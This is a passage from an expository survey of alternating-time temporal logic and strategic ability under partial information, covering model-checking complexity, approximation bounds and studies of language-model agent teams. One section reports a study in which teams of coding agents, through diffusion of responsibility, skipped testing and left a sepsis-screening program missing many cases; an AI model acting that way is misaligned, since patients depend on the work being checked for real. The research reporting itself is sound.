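Suppose they are in Paris in winter. Under one plan, agent 1 goes now, while agent 2 goes at 4 pm if in Paris and at 3 pm if in London. The plan succeeds in Paris and in London in winter, the only situations either agent considers possible, so everybody knows it works. But if they were in London in winter, agent 2 could not rule out summer, when going at 3 pm would fail. Agent 1 therefore cannot count on agent 2 to follow the plan.

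The test for common knowledge includes all three situations, and no uniform joint strategy succeeds in all of them. Paris in winter and London in summer both require agent 1 to go now and agent 2 to go at 4 pm. In London in winter, agent 1 would also go now because it cannot tell the cities apart, and agent 2 would also go at 4 pm because it cannot tell the seasons apart in London, so they would miss each other.

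This argument is good when agents choose their own plans and reason about one another, but the requirement is too strict when agents carry out a given plan. If someone had programmed both agents with the plan, they would meet in Paris.

Belardinelli and colleagues also point out that under their definition, the language needs no separate operator for common knowledge, because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U φ already means that φ is common knowledge in A. φ U φ is true on a path exactly if φ is true at its start, and no strategy can change that. So ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U φ is true exactly if φ is true in every starting state the definition considers.

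Common knowledge of the facts may be impossible to reach. In *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, Farestam and Gurov (2025) study a game between an agent that can act but sees nothing and an agent that cannot act but sees everything except the first agent's actions. They prove that the state of the game can never become common knowledge between the two agents. But a coalition may need common knowledge only of the plan. T and D can agree on what the flags mean before anyone knows which fault will occur.

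### Communication once and communication throughout

If a coalition relies on distributed knowledge, what it can guarantee depends on when its members communicate. In an example of Jamroga's, two trains share a tunnel and crash if both are inside. The controller sees whether each train is away from the tunnel, but it cannot tell a train waiting outside from one that is inside. If one of the trains reports its position, the controller can always prevent a crash in the next step. But a single report is not enough to prevent crashes forever, because the controller's later choices again depend only on what it can see.

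One can instead define ability so that the members pool their observations at every step. D could then base its fix directly on what T sees, without needing the flag. This definition assumes a perfect communication channel. If the real channel carries only two flags, or sometimes fails, the modeller should represent the messages as moves in the game, as the repair example does, so that claims of ability account for the channel's limits.

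### Can language models choose the same plan without talking?

People who cannot communicate often coordinate on an option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. If two people try to win a prize by naming the same number between 1 and 100, they would match only 1% of the time by choosing at random, but many people choose 1, 50 or 100. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions from two earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They ran each question 90 times, with the options in different orders, and measured how often two answers matched.

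When the instructions asked for coordination, the main group of seven open-weight models was competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Models from the same family matched each other more often. More reasoning did not help. One model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option, a rule that works only if both agents see the options in the same order.

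These results are about choosing between plans that everyone already knows are good. They suggest that two copies of the same model have a reasonable chance of giving T's flags the same meaning, especially since "flag 1 means fault 1" is an obvious focal point. But such a habit is weaker than an agreement, and a model from another company may not have it.

Similar habits do harm when a good plan requires agents to act differently from one another. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had agents submit jobs to two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round, in which server A could process six and server B two. All agents saw a record showing that A, which had been down, was working again. When Claude Haiku 5.5 also had a description of how A could recover, all nine agents chose A in all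 24 runs. Six jobs succeeded and B went unused, although an agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed. All five models tested left some capacity unused.

The agents all had the same evidence, so pooling it would not have helped. They lacked a way to divide the roles. A joint strategy in ATL has a separate entry for each named agent, and identical agents can follow it only if each knows which entry is its own. In a further test, Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents numbers without saying what to do with them. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread their requests better and completed more jobs than groups whose members had identical ones. The experiment also involves motivation, since each agent was told to complete its own job and none had the group's total as its goal.

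### Can they use facts that are spread across the team?

Social psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study distributed knowledge. The whole group knows some facts that favour a wrong answer, while each member also has private facts that together reveal the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 such tasks for language models. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate people. One agent knows that the river is almost as high as the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The other two know that a truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked it. These facts rule out both the bridge and the tunnel only when combined.

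Across 15 models, groups chose correctly in 30.1% of cases after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues then used 18 of the tasks to find out where the groups went wrong:

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| every agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| structured discussion | 80.0% | 72.7% |

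In the structured discussion, each agent shared one or two relevant facts per round and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents summarised the evidence and voted. Simply asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective. On three tasks, they reached 47%, compared with 73% for fully informed agents.

The groups had distributed knowledge of the right answer, so they would pass the easiest test of ability. They usually failed because they did not turn it into knowledge that everybody had. If the model of the system includes messages as moves, a winning joint strategy also exists, in which the agents state all their facts and then combine them, but they did not follow it. The percentages probably overstate how often ordinary teams fail, because most of the tasks were selected because GPT-4.1 agents rarely succeeded at them before discussion.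 The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

Agents can communicate honestly and still leave out information the group needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which was delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match, and the two reports together give no information about whether they do. In a larger version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the underlying facts gave it in all 60. Even the facts were not always enough, since a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model given a complete table of 1,024 entries answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 only when it had more room to reason.

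An agent may also fail to find the facts it needs in the material it has been given. *TeamGym* (2026) separates this problem from poor communication by comparing teams whose members receive the decisive facts directly with teams whose members must find them in longer documents. The logical definitions leave out this step because they assume that an agent knows everything that follows from what it observes.

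### When the team knows enough and still fails

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each agent serves a different user with a single coordinator who serves everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, a fully booked clinic has to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displace. The facts that make a case urgent arrive either in one call or scattered over several calls, sometimes from different people. The table shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient a new one:

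| Model | One call: team | One call: coordinator | Scattered: team | Scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |

For GPT-5.6-sol, the team's disadvantage grows from 4 to 36 percentage points when the facts are scattered, so this result bears on distributed knowledge. For Opus 5, the disadvantage is about the same whether or not the facts are scattered. In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted. These agents often booked a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. The Opus 5 teams' success rate across both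 conditions rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, when they were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. Much of their problem was therefore how they set priorities.

Motivation and division of labour matter even more in another setting, where researchers' agents share a budget for computing jobs. Opus 5 teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Each agent had its own user's jobs to look after, and nobody was responsible for deciding which jobs mattered most. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a team lead improved the Claude teams' results at every size.

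In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight coder agents, all running on the same Claude model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents sacrificed, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

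Programs written by teams caught fewer cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they tried to fix it less often. Differences in testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. Another language model judged these behaviours from the transcripts. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased it, but it had to support each finding with a quotation.

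None of the three kinds of group knowledge explains this result well. If nobody tests the program, the team does not even have distributed knowledge of the harm. If an agent notices the harm but considers dealing with it another agent's job, sharing the information may change nothing. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The leader in Jamroga's logic only has to recognise a winning plan, because the others are assumed to carry it out.

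## Can ability under partial information be checked by computer?

The answer depends mainly on what the agents remember. For memoryless agents, a program can always find out whether a coalition has a given ability, although the search may take far too long. For coalitions of agents with perfect recall, no program can give the right answer for every model. The efficient method for perfect information fails in both cases.

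### Why working backwards fails

That method starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds the states from which the coalition can force the next state into the set. One can try to adapt it to partial information by allowing only uniform actions in each round. This table shows what then happens in the repair example if D sees only the flag:

| | D alone, objective ability | T and D, subjective ability |
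|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | ok | ok |
| Round 1 | t11, t12, t21, t22 | nothing |
| Round 2 | s1, s2 | |
| Round 3 | q0 | |
| Result for q0 | can repair | cannot repair |
| Correct answer | cannot repair | can repair |

For D alone, the algorithm adds t11 because fix 1 works there and t21 because fix 2 works there. No uniform strategy contains both choices, but the algorithm doesn't detect this because it never compares its choices for different states.

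The algorithm makes the opposite mistake for T and D. With subjective ability, neither fix counts as a success in t11 or t21, so the algorithm stops before it reaches the states where T chooses a flag. It therefore misses both winning plans, each of which allows only one of t11 and t21 to occur.

The cause is that the fixpoint equivalences fail under partial information. Jamroga and colleagues cite a proof that, for memoryless agents, no simple fixpoint equation built from one-step abilities can express long-term ability.

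### Searching through whole strategies

A correct algorithm has to consider whole strategies. Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga, in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a simple method of Schobbens's for memoryless agents:

1. Guess a uniform joint strategy.
2. Remove all transitions that this strategy rules out.
3. Use the ordinary CTL algorithm to check that the goal comes about on all remaining paths.

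In the repair example, this means at most four attempts for D and 16 for T and D together. The number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of situations an agent can tell apart. An agent with two actions in each of 30 such situations has more than a billion.

If the formula has a single coalition operator and no negation in front of it, the problem is NP-complete, so a solution is easy to verify but may be hard to find. Full ATL is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given instant answers to NP questions. The algorithm uses these answers to evaluate the innermost coalition operators first, then works outwards.

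For ATL∗, the last step checks an LTL formula, which takes polynomial space. A program can try every memoryless strategy in turn within the same space, so the whole problem is also complete for polynomial space. Checking ATL∗ therefore takes less computation for memoryless agents than for agents with perfect information and perfect recall, where it takes doubly exponential time.

Pilecki and colleagues built a tool called SMC around this method and tested it on a game with three castles. Workers attack other castles or defend their own, and each sees only which castles have fallen and whether it can currently defend. They asked whether the workers of two castles can bring down the third.

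| Agents, including the environment | Perfect information (MCMAS) | Partial information (SMC) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 0.07 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 6 | 0.25 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| 7 | 1 second | 3.4 seconds |
| 8 | 2 seconds | 256 seconds |

SMC shortens the search by ignoring choices in states that a strategy never reaches. The version in the table also fixes the coalition's choices along only one path. In the smallest game, this reduces about 430 million joint strategies to 283, and the first one SMC tried succeeded. For a goal that the coalition could not reach, SMC had to try all 283, which took 5.4 seconds instead of 0.1. This fast version can miss winning strategies, but the complete version found no answer for eight agents within ten minutes.

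Restricting strategies to memoryless ones may make a negative answer misleading, as it would for T and D with the disappearing flag. Adding memory to the states avoids this but enlarges the model.

### Perfect recall and the Turing machine

With perfect recall, there can be infinitely many strategies to try. Alur and colleagues stated in 2002 that ATL model checking is then undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every model. They relied on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, and many later articles repeated the result without a proof. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) finally gave a direct proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017) point out in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* that undecidability also follows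 from a theorem by Peterson, Reif and Azhar about games with several players.

Dima and Ţiplea's proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite program and an unlimited tape whose cells they read and rewrite one at a time. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt, which is known as the halting problem. The proof turns any Turing machine into a finite game with three agents in which ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly when the machine never halts. A model checker that worked for all games would therefore solve the halting problem.

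The construction stores the tape in the set of all histories that could have occurred, because the states of a finite game cannot hold an unlimited tape. Agent 3, the opponent, sees everything and decides which part of the tape a run represents: the left border, a cell, or a separator between two cells. The last states of all possible histories of the same length, placed side by side, describe the whole tape.

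Agents 1 and 2 see only a few signals while agent 3 makes this decision, so each of them confuses certain neighbouring parts. In the following line, the number between two parts is the agent that cannot tell them apart:

left border – 2 – cell 1 – 1 – separator 1 – 2 – cell 2 – 1 – separator 2 – 2 – cell 3 ...

A uniform strategy prescribes the same action for both parts, and this carries information along the tape. Suppose that the machine is reading cell 1 and its program tells it to move right:

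1. In the history for cell 1, agent 1 can avoid an error only by taking the action that names this move.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell cell 1 from separator 1, so it takes the same action in the history for separator 1, where the state then records the move.
3. In the next step, agent 2 can avoid an error at separator 1 only by taking the action that names the move.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell separator 1 from cell 2, so it does the same at cell 2, where the state then records that the machine has arrived.

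Two steps of the game thus simulate one step of the machine. When the machine moves left, the two agents swap roles. If the machine halts, the agents can no longer avoid an error, so they can keep ok true forever if and only if the machine runs forever.

The agents need perfect recall because they can tell distant cells apart only by remembering when they saw each signal. Dima and Ţiplea note that the agents need only primitive recursive strategies, which are those a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. They also say that the construction works whether or not the agents must know that their strategy succeeds.

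Because the problem is undecidable, no program can answer correctly for every game, but many particular games are still easy to check. The repair example ends after three steps, so even with perfect recall, T and D have only 16 joint strategies to check. Any goal with a fixed deadline is also decidable, because only finitely many histories matter.

### Why a single agent is easier

The simulation needs two agents that confuse different parts of the tape. For a single agent with perfect recall, an algorithm can replace the history with the set of states the system could be in, given everything the agent has observed and done. These sets become the states of a new game, in which the agent has perfect information because it always knows which set applies. The backward algorithm therefore works again.

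In the repair example, D starts with the set {q0}. After E's move, the set is {s1, s2}, because either fault may have occurred. If T then raises flag 1, the set becomes {t11, t21}. Each fix could then lead to ok or down, so D cannot force the set {ok}. The algorithm correctly finds that D cannot guarantee the repair.

The drawback is the number of sets. Nine states have 511 nonempty sets, and a hundred states have more than 10³⁰. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) states that the problem for a single agent is EXPTIME-complete.

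This method does not carry over to T and D in general, because what D can infer from a flag depends on T's strategy, which the algorithm has yet to find. The table sums up the cost of model checking for each type of strategy:

| Strategies | ATL | ATL∗ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, memoryless | polynomial time | polynomial space | Jamroga and colleagues for ATL; the argument above for ATL∗ |
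| Perfect information, perfect recall | polynomial time | doubly exponential time | Alur and colleagues |
| Partial information, memoryless | Δ₂ᵖ | polynomial space | Jamroga and colleagues for ATL; the argument above for ATL∗ |
| Partial information, perfect recall, one agent | exponential time | decidable | Mikulski and colleagues for ATL; Berthon and colleagues for ATL∗ |
| Partial information, perfect recall, any coalition | undecidable | undecidable | Dima and Ţiplea |

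Each problem with a stated cost is complete for its class, so these bounds are exact.

### Restrictions that make coalitions decidable

One way to keep perfect recall is to restrict what each agent sees. Agents have hierarchical observation if they can be ranked so that each sees everything the agents below it see. T and D meet this condition because T sees the whole state. Agents 1 and 2 in the Turing machine game do not, because each sees signals that the other misses.

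Berthon and colleagues proved that model checking is decidable for ATL∗ with perfect recall if observation is hierarchical. It remains decidable if the ranking of agents changes during a run or temporarily disappears. Decidable means only that the program will finish eventually. The restriction also excludes teams of specialists in which each member knows something the others do not, such as the four agents in the evacuation task.

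The problem also becomes decidable if all members of a coalition have the same information, or if they share everything they observe. The coalition then behaves like a single agent, so an algorithm can again track one set of possible states. However, the model then can't represent realistic limits on communication between the members.

Other researchers allow only public actions, which every agent can see. Poker after the deal roughly fits this restriction, since players hide their cards but not their bets. A system in which an agent can change a file without the others noticing does not fit.

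Ferrando and Malvone (2021), in *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, give a procedure that accepts any model but sometimes returns no answer. It searches for parts of the model where the coalition has perfect information and checks abilities there. It counts a run that leaves such a part as a failure when proving an ability and as a success when refuting one. It then treats the results as propositions and checks the rest of the formula on the whole model.

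In one example, a Mars rover does not know which of its components a mechanic checked before the mission. Once the mission is under way, the rover always knows its exact state. It still needs memory, because its state is the same before and after it photographs a rock, but it must act differently afterward. The procedure's worst-case complexity is about the same as that of checking ATL∗ with perfect information.

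### Upper and lower bounds

A checker can also approximate the answer. Assuming perfect information gives an upper bound. For memoryless strategies and subjective ability, Jamroga and colleagues add a lower bound, which is true only if the coalition has the ability. They compute it by a corrected form of working backwards.

The algorithm first sorts the states into groups. Each group consists of the states that count together for common knowledge among the coalition's members. For a goal of the form F p, the algorithm then proceeds as follows:

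1. Start with the states in which every member knows that p is true.
2. Add a whole group if a single uniform joint strategy leads from all its states into the current set. The system may first take several steps within the group.
3. Repeat this until no further group qualifies.

Since the algorithm fixes the actions for a whole group at once, its choices from different rounds cannot conflict, and together they form a uniform strategy. For single agents, computing both bounds takes polynomial time. If the bounds agree, they give the exact answer.

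In the repair example, the lower and upper bounds disagree in q0. The lower bound is false because no single fix works in both t11 and t21, while the upper bound is true. This happens both for D alone, which cannot guarantee the repair, and for T and D together, who can. The lower bound is false for T and D even though they have winning plans, because it does not account for what D can infer from the plan. The three-castles game has a similar problem, since its states do not record the coalition's earlier moves.

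The bounds did much better on the end of a bridge game. The declarer plays her own cards and her partner's, which everyone can see, while the opponents' hands are hidden. The question is whether she can win more than half of the remaining tricks. Jamroga and colleagues used small decks and compared their bounds with an exact search by MCMAS:

| Cards left per player | States | Lower bound | Upper bound | Exact search |
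|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.0001 seconds | 0.00007 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| 2 | 310 | 0.002 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| 3 | 12,626 | 0.16 seconds | 0.05 seconds | no answer in 48 hours |
| 4 | 534,722 | 172 seconds | 2.6 seconds | no answer in 48 hours |
| 5 | 2,443,467 | 76 hours | 32 minutes | no answer in 48 hours |

The two bounds agreed in every game tested, so they settled the question each time. The tests used 20 random deals for most deck sizes but only one deal for the largest, which had 20 cards. Jamroga and colleagues found by hand that the gap between the bounds grows for bigger decks.

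Another test used an absent-minded declarer, who does not see the cards played until the end of each trick. The bounds agreed in 90% of deals with two cards per player and 80% with three. When the algorithm did not allow several steps within a group, agreement fell to 5% and 30%.

An exact search can be fast when the answer is no. In a voting model with 3,375 states, MCMAS took 0.04 seconds to find that a voter could not escape a coercer's pressure, but it had not found the coercer's winning strategy after 48 hours. The bounds settled both questions in well under a second, not counting the half second it took to build the model.

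*STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the Strategic Verifier (STV), a tool that offers this approximation and a search through strategies. The 2021 version adds two ways to work with smaller models. If agents act independently, many orders of the same actions lead to the same result, and the tool can leave most of them out. A user can also propose a simpler model by hand, and the tool checks whether the coalition has the same abilities in both models. Finding such a model automatically is at least as hard as the original problem. Earlier case studies of elections motivated these additions, because the number of states had made it impossible to verify anything but toy models.

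### Checking the members one at a time

A large part of the cost comes from combining all agents into a single model. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids this by checking each agent against a simplified description of the others. For T and D, the argument could go like this:

1. Assume that the flag always has the same number as the fault. D can then guarantee the repair by applying the fix with the flag's number.
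2. T can guarantee this assumption by raising the matching flag.
3. So T and D together can guarantee the repair.

Each check concerns the ability of one agent, and the assumption is simply the agreed meaning of the flags.

Mikulski and colleagues developed two schemes of this kind for ATL∗ with partial information. Both are sound, meaning they never confirm an ability the coalition lacks. The more complex one is also complete, meaning it confirms every ability the coalition has, while the simpler one may miss some. Both schemes work for memoryless agents and for agents with perfect recall, so they can replace an undecidable question about a coalition with several questions about single agents, each of which can be answered in exponential time.

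This is consistent with the undecidability result, because the checks need suitable assumptions that no program can find in every case. The schemes also exclude the operator X, because the agents in these models act at their own pace and "the next step" has no clear meaning for the group.

### Probabilistic ATL and a rocket

In probabilistic ATL (PATL), the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≥p ψ means that coalition A has a joint strategy that makes ψ true with probability at least p, whatever strategies the others follow. A joint move in the model gives a probability for each possible next state instead of determining a single one, and strategies may also be random. Once every agent has a strategy, the probability of ψ is well defined. In the repair example, suppose D sees only the flag and tosses a coin to choose a fix. D then restores the service with probability 1/2 whatever E and T do, so ⟨⟨D⟩⟩^≥0.5 F ok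 is true, although ⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok is false in ordinary ATL. D cannot guarantee a higher probability, because E might also toss a coin while T always raises the same flag. If the faults occurred by chance and 90% of them were fault 1, D could restore the service with probability 0.9 by always applying fix 1.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses PATL to study the Perun, an 11.5-metre Polish rocket designed to carry experiments to an altitude of 150 kilometres. At each step, the rocket can keep its engine running or switch it off. The probabilities come from test flights and a simulator. The rocket is on course if its position, speed and orientation are close to the planned ones. In one version of the model, the rocket knows its exact state, while in another its sensors give only whole numbers. A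 third version has perfect information and no probabilities.

The table shows STV's results for time steps of one second, which give 1,102 states:

| Requirement | No probabilities | At least 0.5, exact state | At least 0.5, rounded sensors | At least 0.9, exact state | At least 0.9, rounded sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish on course | true | true | false | false | false |
| Be on course whenever the engine is off | true | true | false | false | false |
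| Finish on course or with the engine off | true | true | true | true | false |

In each row, less information removes a guarantee and never adds one, as the theory predicts for formulas without negated abilities. A safety case that assumed exact sensors would therefore be wrong about the last requirement at the 0.9 level.

The results are less reliable as statements about the rocket, because they can change with the time step. With exact information and a threshold of 0.5, the requirement about being on course whenever the engine is off is true for time steps of 1 and 0.2 seconds but false for 0.5 and 0.1 seconds.

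The positive results in the column without probabilities are not worst-case guarantees for the model with probabilities. A strategy that succeeds in all weather should succeed with probability 1, yet in the model with probabilities the first two requirements fail at 0.9 even with exact information. The model without probabilities must therefore treat the weather differently, perhaps by letting the rocket choose among the weather's effects.

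STV took 0.09 seconds to check the requirement to finish on course without probabilities, using time steps of 0.2 seconds and 5,602 states. With probabilities, it took 17 to 27 minutes for exact information and 30 to 35 minutes for rounded sensors. With 11,210 states, it found no answer in four hours. Probabilities increased the running time far more than partial information did, but the coalition had only one member.

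*Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski, 2025) has since extended assume-guarantee reasoning to PATL. Some of its schemes required a new operator for what a coalition can achieve "at most", because the usual guarantees cover only what it can achieve "at least".

### Letting a language model guess

Checking a given strategy usually takes much less computation than searching for one. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to propose strategies. The paper works with NatATL, a version of ATL that allows only simple strategies. In the memoryless form it tests, a strategy is an ordered list of rules, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. D's part of a winning plan would be "if flag 1 is up,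 apply fix 1; if flag 2 is up, apply fix 2; otherwise wait". The formula limits the total length of the conditions to a number k, and the number of candidate strategies grows exponentially with k.

The language model, Qwen3-32B, receives the game and the formula and proposes rules for each coalition member. The model checker VITAMIN accepts the proposal only if it is short enough and achieves the goal on every path. Otherwise, the language model receives VITAMIN's diagnosis and tries again, unless an ordinary ATL check shows that no strategy of any length would work.

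This procedure was 92% accurate on 1,411 test cases. In 41 cases the language model proposed a strategy that failed the check, and in 72 it proposed none although ordinary ATL showed that some strategy existed. Some of those 72 may not be mistakes, because the existing strategy could be longer than k allows. These figures exclude 51 cases in which the output was cut off.

The procedure handled games with up to 50 states, coalitions of 11 agents and k up to 100 in about 200 seconds. An older tool that tries all simple strategies took 312 seconds for 12 states and timed out at 14. For six states, however, the older tool took less than a second, while the new one took about 70 seconds. The comparison is rough because the coalitions and the limits on k also differed. Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, ran in compressed form on a single graphics card, so current models would probably find more strategies.

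A positive answer is as trustworthy as the checker, even if the language model is unreliable. A negative answer is conclusive only if the ATL check has ruled out every strategy. Otherwise, the language model may have missed one that works.

These games have no observation relations, so a rule may refer to a fact that the agent cannot observe. D could receive the rule "if fault 1 has occurred, apply fix 1", and the checker would accept it. Handling partial information would require limiting each agent's conditions to propositions that the agent can observe. Every list of rules would then be a uniform strategy, and checking it would be no harder than before.

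## Does ability still mean anything when the agents are trained policies?

The methods of the previous section search for a strategy that works. A deployed agent already follows a fixed strategy, the policy it learned in training. Suppose that D trained mostly on incidents with fault 1 and learned to apply fix 1 whichever flag it sees. T always raises the flag that matches the fault. The formula ⟨⟨T, D⟩⟩F ok is true in q0 because two winning joint strategies exist, yet the service goes down whenever fault 2 occurs.

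This is a serious objection to using ATL for trained agents. A person who learns that a winning strategy exists can look for it and adopt it, but D will keep applying fix 1 until someone retrains it or changes its input. So an ability claim may be true because of strategies that no agent in the system follows, or false because of behaviour that the outsiders' policies never produce. For example, if D sees only the flag, ⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok is false because T might raise the wrong flag, even though this T never does.

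### Could, does and cannot

The word "can" mixes up three questions, and the objection concerns only one of them:

| Question | Formal version | Answer in q0 if D sees only the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Could some policy do it? | ⟨⟨T, D⟩⟩F ok | Yes, if T and D agree on what the flags mean. |
| Does this policy do it? | F ok on every path that the two policies allow | No, fault 2 brings the service down. |
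| Can no policy do it? | ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok | True of D alone, because no policy of D's handles every flag T might raise. |

Only the answer to "does" depends on what the agents have learned. The other two cover all policies, so they stay the same when a developer replaces one policy with another. A developer who writes that a coding agent "cannot delete the database" should therefore state whether the agent has never deleted it in tests or lacks the permission to delete it.

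### Fixing the policies

If the policies are memoryless, we can answer the "does" question with the last two steps of Schobbens's method from the previous section. We delete the transitions that the policies of A's members rule out, then check the remaining paths. Each member now has exactly one action in every state, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true exactly if ψ is true on all remaining paths, which is what ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means.

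The question about ability is now whether the goal holds on every path. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) points out that, for ATL goals, the CTL algorithm can check this in polynomial time. With the policies described above, two paths remain from q0. Fault 1 leads to ok and fault 2 leads to down, so F ok does not hold on every path.

The same paper also removes transitions for memoryless outsiders with partial information, so a coalition no longer has to guard against paths those outsiders could never produce.

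### Formulas that name strategies

A company often knows some agents' policies and not others'. It may have trained D itself and bought T from a supplier. *Alternating-time temporal logic with explicit strategies* (Walther, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) introduced ATLES, a version of ATL for such cases. A formula can name strategies and list the agents committed to them. The other members of the coalition choose freely, and everyone else may do anything.

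Let "follow" be D's strategy of applying the fix with the flag's number. In a notation Troquard and Walther suggest in *ATL with contexts*, ⟨⟨T : D ↦ follow⟩⟩F ok means that T can ensure the repair if D follows the flag. This is true in q0, but so is ⟨⟨T : D ↦ follow⟩⟩G ¬ok, because T can also raise the wrong flag every time. If D instead always applies fix 1, E alone decides the outcome by its choice of fault. So D's policy determines who has power over the service. Following the flag makes good use of an honest T, but it also gives complete control to an attacker who takes over T.

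Fixing the policy of an agent outside a coalition can only add to what the coalition can guarantee, because the coalition then has fewer behaviours to withstand, whereas fixing a member's policy can only take abilities away.

A formula in ATLES can refer to the same strategy in several places, which even ATL∗ does not allow. This solves the problem with nested abilities from an earlier section, where T and D lose their subjective ability halfway through a plan that is certain to work. With named strategies, the plan can stay in force. Let "match" be T's strategy of raising the flag that matches the fault. The following formula is true in q0:

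⟨⟨∅ : T ↦ match, D ↦ follow⟩⟩G ⟨⟨∅ : T ↦ match, D ↦ follow⟩⟩F ok

Strategies in ATLES may depend on the whole state, so the modeller has to make sure that each agent can observe what its named strategy requires.

Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga call ATL strategies "revocable" in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, meaning that the agent is no longer bound by its strategy when the goal is evaluated. Suppose an agent can delete a database at any time. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(¬deleted ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X deleted) means that the agent can leave the database alone forever while always remaining able to delete it. This is true in ATL, but false if the agent has to keep its strategy, because a strategy of never deleting anything will not delete the database in the next step. The revocable reading fits an agent that someone might retrain or take over, and the irrevocable reading fits an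 agent whose policy will stay as it is.

van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005), in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, had already made strategies part of the language, so that a formula could state what would follow if an agent committed itself to one. Schnoor (2010), in *Explicit Strategies and Quantification for ATL with Incomplete Information and Probabilistic Games*, combined explicit strategies with partial information and probability, both of which matter for trained agents.

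### What a single run reveals

Troquard and Walther also study a logic that keeps track of the strategies agents are currently following. They define an operator for what a coalition's current strategies ensure. The operator releases everyone else from their strategies and checks all remaining paths, so it expresses the "does" question inside the logic.

Philosophers of action had already found that a state and a path usually do not determine which strategy a coalition is following. Suppose a log records fault 1, flag 1, fix 1 and a restored service. D may have followed the flag, or it may apply fix 1 every time. The two policies would act differently only if the flag were different, and the log contains no such run. A successful run therefore doesn't show that D's policy ensures success, and neither does a long series of successful runs that all had the same fault.

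### Several copies of one policy

Strategy logic goes further than ATLES by letting formulas quantify over strategies and assign them to agents. The operator ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy x such that", and (a, x) means "agent a follows x". Together, these operators can express game-theoretic ideas such as Nash equilibrium.

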